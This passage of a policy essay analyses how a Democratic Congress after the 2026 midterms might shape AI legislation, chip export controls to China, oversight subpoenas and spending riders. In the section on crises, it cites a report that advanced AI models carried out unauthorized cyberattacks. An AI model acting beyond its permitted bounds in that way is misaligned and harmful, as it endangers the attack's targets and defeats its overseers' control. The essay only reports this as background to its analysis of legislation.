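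The trade would succeed only if most Democrats accepted some preemption and Trump wanted it enough to accept binding rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is more cautious than Hashim. The December 7 Lawfare article predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the midterms but that a federal standard could follow. Both could happen if the federal law preempted state laws on only a few subjects.

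### An override or a crisis

Overriding a veto would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to break with the president. Many of the Republicans who remain after the November elections hold safe seats, where a primary challenger is a bigger threat than a Democrat. Two Republican senators, Bill Cassidy and John Cornyn, lost their primaries in 2026. Members who see those losses as a warning will avoid a public fight with Trump, even though the general election gives the party as a whole a reason to change course.

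A bill controlling chip sales to China would have the best chance of a veto override, because prominent Republicans already support such controls and can defend the vote as a matter of national security. Fewer Republicans are committed to safety rules for American developers. An override would be unlikely in either case, since Congress rarely overrides a veto.

A crisis could change the positions of both Trump and many Republicans. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters in early November that a crisis could create enough support to overcome presidential opposition, and that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". He gave no number, so it's hard to know how far he and Hashim agree.

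Harm alone may not be enough to make Congress pass an AI safety law. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that advanced models have already "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks", and Congress has not passed one in response. An event that led to a law would have to be serious, clearly caused by AI and still in the news when a bill reached the floor. Members would probably use a bill that was already written, so sponsors have good reason to refine bills that cannot pass today.

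The executive branch would move first, since it can use export controls without a new law. After a crisis, Congress might be deciding whether to confirm, limit or replace restrictions already in force.

If the chip bills do not become law before January, chip exports seem the most likely of these subjects to produce a law in 2027 or 2028. The bills have Republican sponsors, a sympathetic committee chair and an obvious larger bill to which they could be attached. A modest law on data center costs or disclosure seems the next most likely, since candidates from both parties campaigned on electricity bills. An audit law is possible but depends on the preemption trade. A general pause would require nearly all of the current political conditions to change.

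### What the majority can do without a signature

Control of committees gives Democrats the power to compel evidence. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects a major change in congressional oversight. WilmerHale predicts close scrutiny of how the Commerce Department licensed chips for China, whether political or industry pressure influenced the licensing, and how the department prevents resale. Democrats Ron Wyden and Richard Neal had already begun investigating the government's cut of NVIDIA's China sales while in the minority, when they could not compel answers.

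AI companies will face congressional oversight too. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to explain their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools acted in ways their designers had not intended. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. WilmerHale's *After the Election* (2026) warns companies that several committees may pursue the same issue at once, each with its own subpoenas.

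Subpoenas work better against companies than against the administration. If an official refuses to comply, the chamber can refer the official for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to bring charges. The chamber can also sue, which takes time. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. A similar delay over chip licenses would outlast the new Congress. NVIDIA has no such protection, and its emails with Commerce Department officials could reveal much of what the department withheld.

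ECRA bars committee members from disclosing the confidential export license records they obtain unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Democrats could not win such a vote in the minority, but with a majority they could publish the terms of an H200 license, though they would have to justify exposing a company's trade secrets.

Spending bills give Congress more leverage. The president can veto them like any other bill, but he needs them to keep the government open and cannot get them without Democratic votes. One sentence in the Commerce Department's budget could forbid BIS to spend anything on approving B200 sales to China. Since those sales are illegal without a license, the effect would be close to a ban for as long as the budget lasted, usually a year. Cutting BIS's total budget would be a mistake for members who want stricter controls, because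 the agency would have fewer people to catch smugglers.

The Senate can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees. With 44 Republicans, he needs six Democrats to reach a tie that the vice president can break. Committee chairs can deny a nominee a hearing, and a single senator can slow a confirmation by objecting to a quick vote, a tactic called a hold. Democrats could ask for a published policy on chip licenses in return for confirming the next head of BIS. Trump could respond with temporary officials, who can generally serve for 210 days and sometimes much longer. He could also rely on the National Security Council's staff, who don't need confirmation and helped direct the November rule on rented chips.

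The Congressional Review Act lets both chambers cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority, with no filibuster in the Senate. But the president can veto the cancellation, and he is unlikely to sign away a rule that his own administration has just issued. The act is therefore of limited use to Democrats, who would need only four more Senate votes to break a filibuster but 11 more to override a veto.

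### Would this restrain the president or push him further?

Some evidence suggests that the president will act alone more often. Kaufman and Rogowski linked divided government to more presidential directives, especially less visible ones, and Trump already sets chip policy partly through letters to companies and private agreements. If Democrats refuse to pass the laws he wants, he will have even less reason to work through Congress, and ECRA will still give him most of the authority he needs.

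But Trump will have less room to defy Congress on any one decision, because an override will take fewer Republicans. Reversing the H200 decision over a veto would have taken 20 Republican senators in 2026 and would take 11 in 2027. Trump might lose 11 if he allowed B200 sales to China, but hardly anyone would object to a tighter rule on smuggling.

Oversight can also change what the president does without making him act less often. The threat of hearings may have had this effect on the November rule on rented chips. Publicity also makes some deals riskier. An official who knows that Warren may obtain the license file has a reason to write down a security justification, and perhaps to reject a deal that lacks one.

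The most likely result is therefore more executive action on chips, with tighter restrictions on China than there would have been under a Republican Congress. Informal deals will be harder to defend but will not disappear. Oversight would restrain AI model policy less than chip policy, because the administration keeps its early-access framework secret and Congress has set no legal standard for judging it.

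### What could change the odds later

Trump cannot run again, so a new president will take office in January 2029. A Democratic president could sign the bills that Trump vetoed. Republicans hold 18 of the 34 Senate seats up for election in 2028, and a net gain of four would give Democrats 60 votes. A Republican president more concerned about China than about chip sales could also sign strict export controls. Either could revoke Trump's AI orders on the first day.

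The Senate could end the filibuster for bills by simple majority, as it did for most nominees in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. The change would pass even if five Democrats voted against it. Democrats would gain little from it while Trump is president, because overriding his veto would still take 67 Senate votes. It would matter much more in 2029 if one party held the White House and both chambers. Chip laws would then be easier to pass, but also easier for the next majority to repeal, so a statute would be a less durable alternative to a BIS rule than it is now.

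Both sides of the debate over AI regulation now fund campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025 from donors including investors and OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger rules. Hashim reports that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, its only competitive race on election night, while safety groups won big. He concludes that members of Congress will fear the industry's money less. That one defeat is weak evidence for his conclusion, because Republicans lost nine Senate seats that year and the candidate might have lost however much the fund had spent.

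Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported that Democrats launched a $4 million advertising campaign on AI against Republicans in four competitive House races. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests and ballot measures, although more than 30 measures to restrict data centers passed. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, wrote, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," and expects the industry to keep its influence whichever party wins.

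Americans strongly favor AI regulation in principle. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A Reuters poll published in October found that most voters wanted new government rules.

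A senator can't tell from those answers how to vote on preemption or a compute threshold. Someone who wants guardrails may be thinking of chatbots for children, electricity prices or superintelligence, and few people have a view on performance density. Investors have a narrower interest and watch the details. Smith notes that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the midterms, and Reuters attributed the selling partly to fear that Congress would slow AI development and partly to doubt that the industry's huge investments would pay off. Companies with that much at stake will lobby on every clause, while most voters will notice only whether Congress acted.
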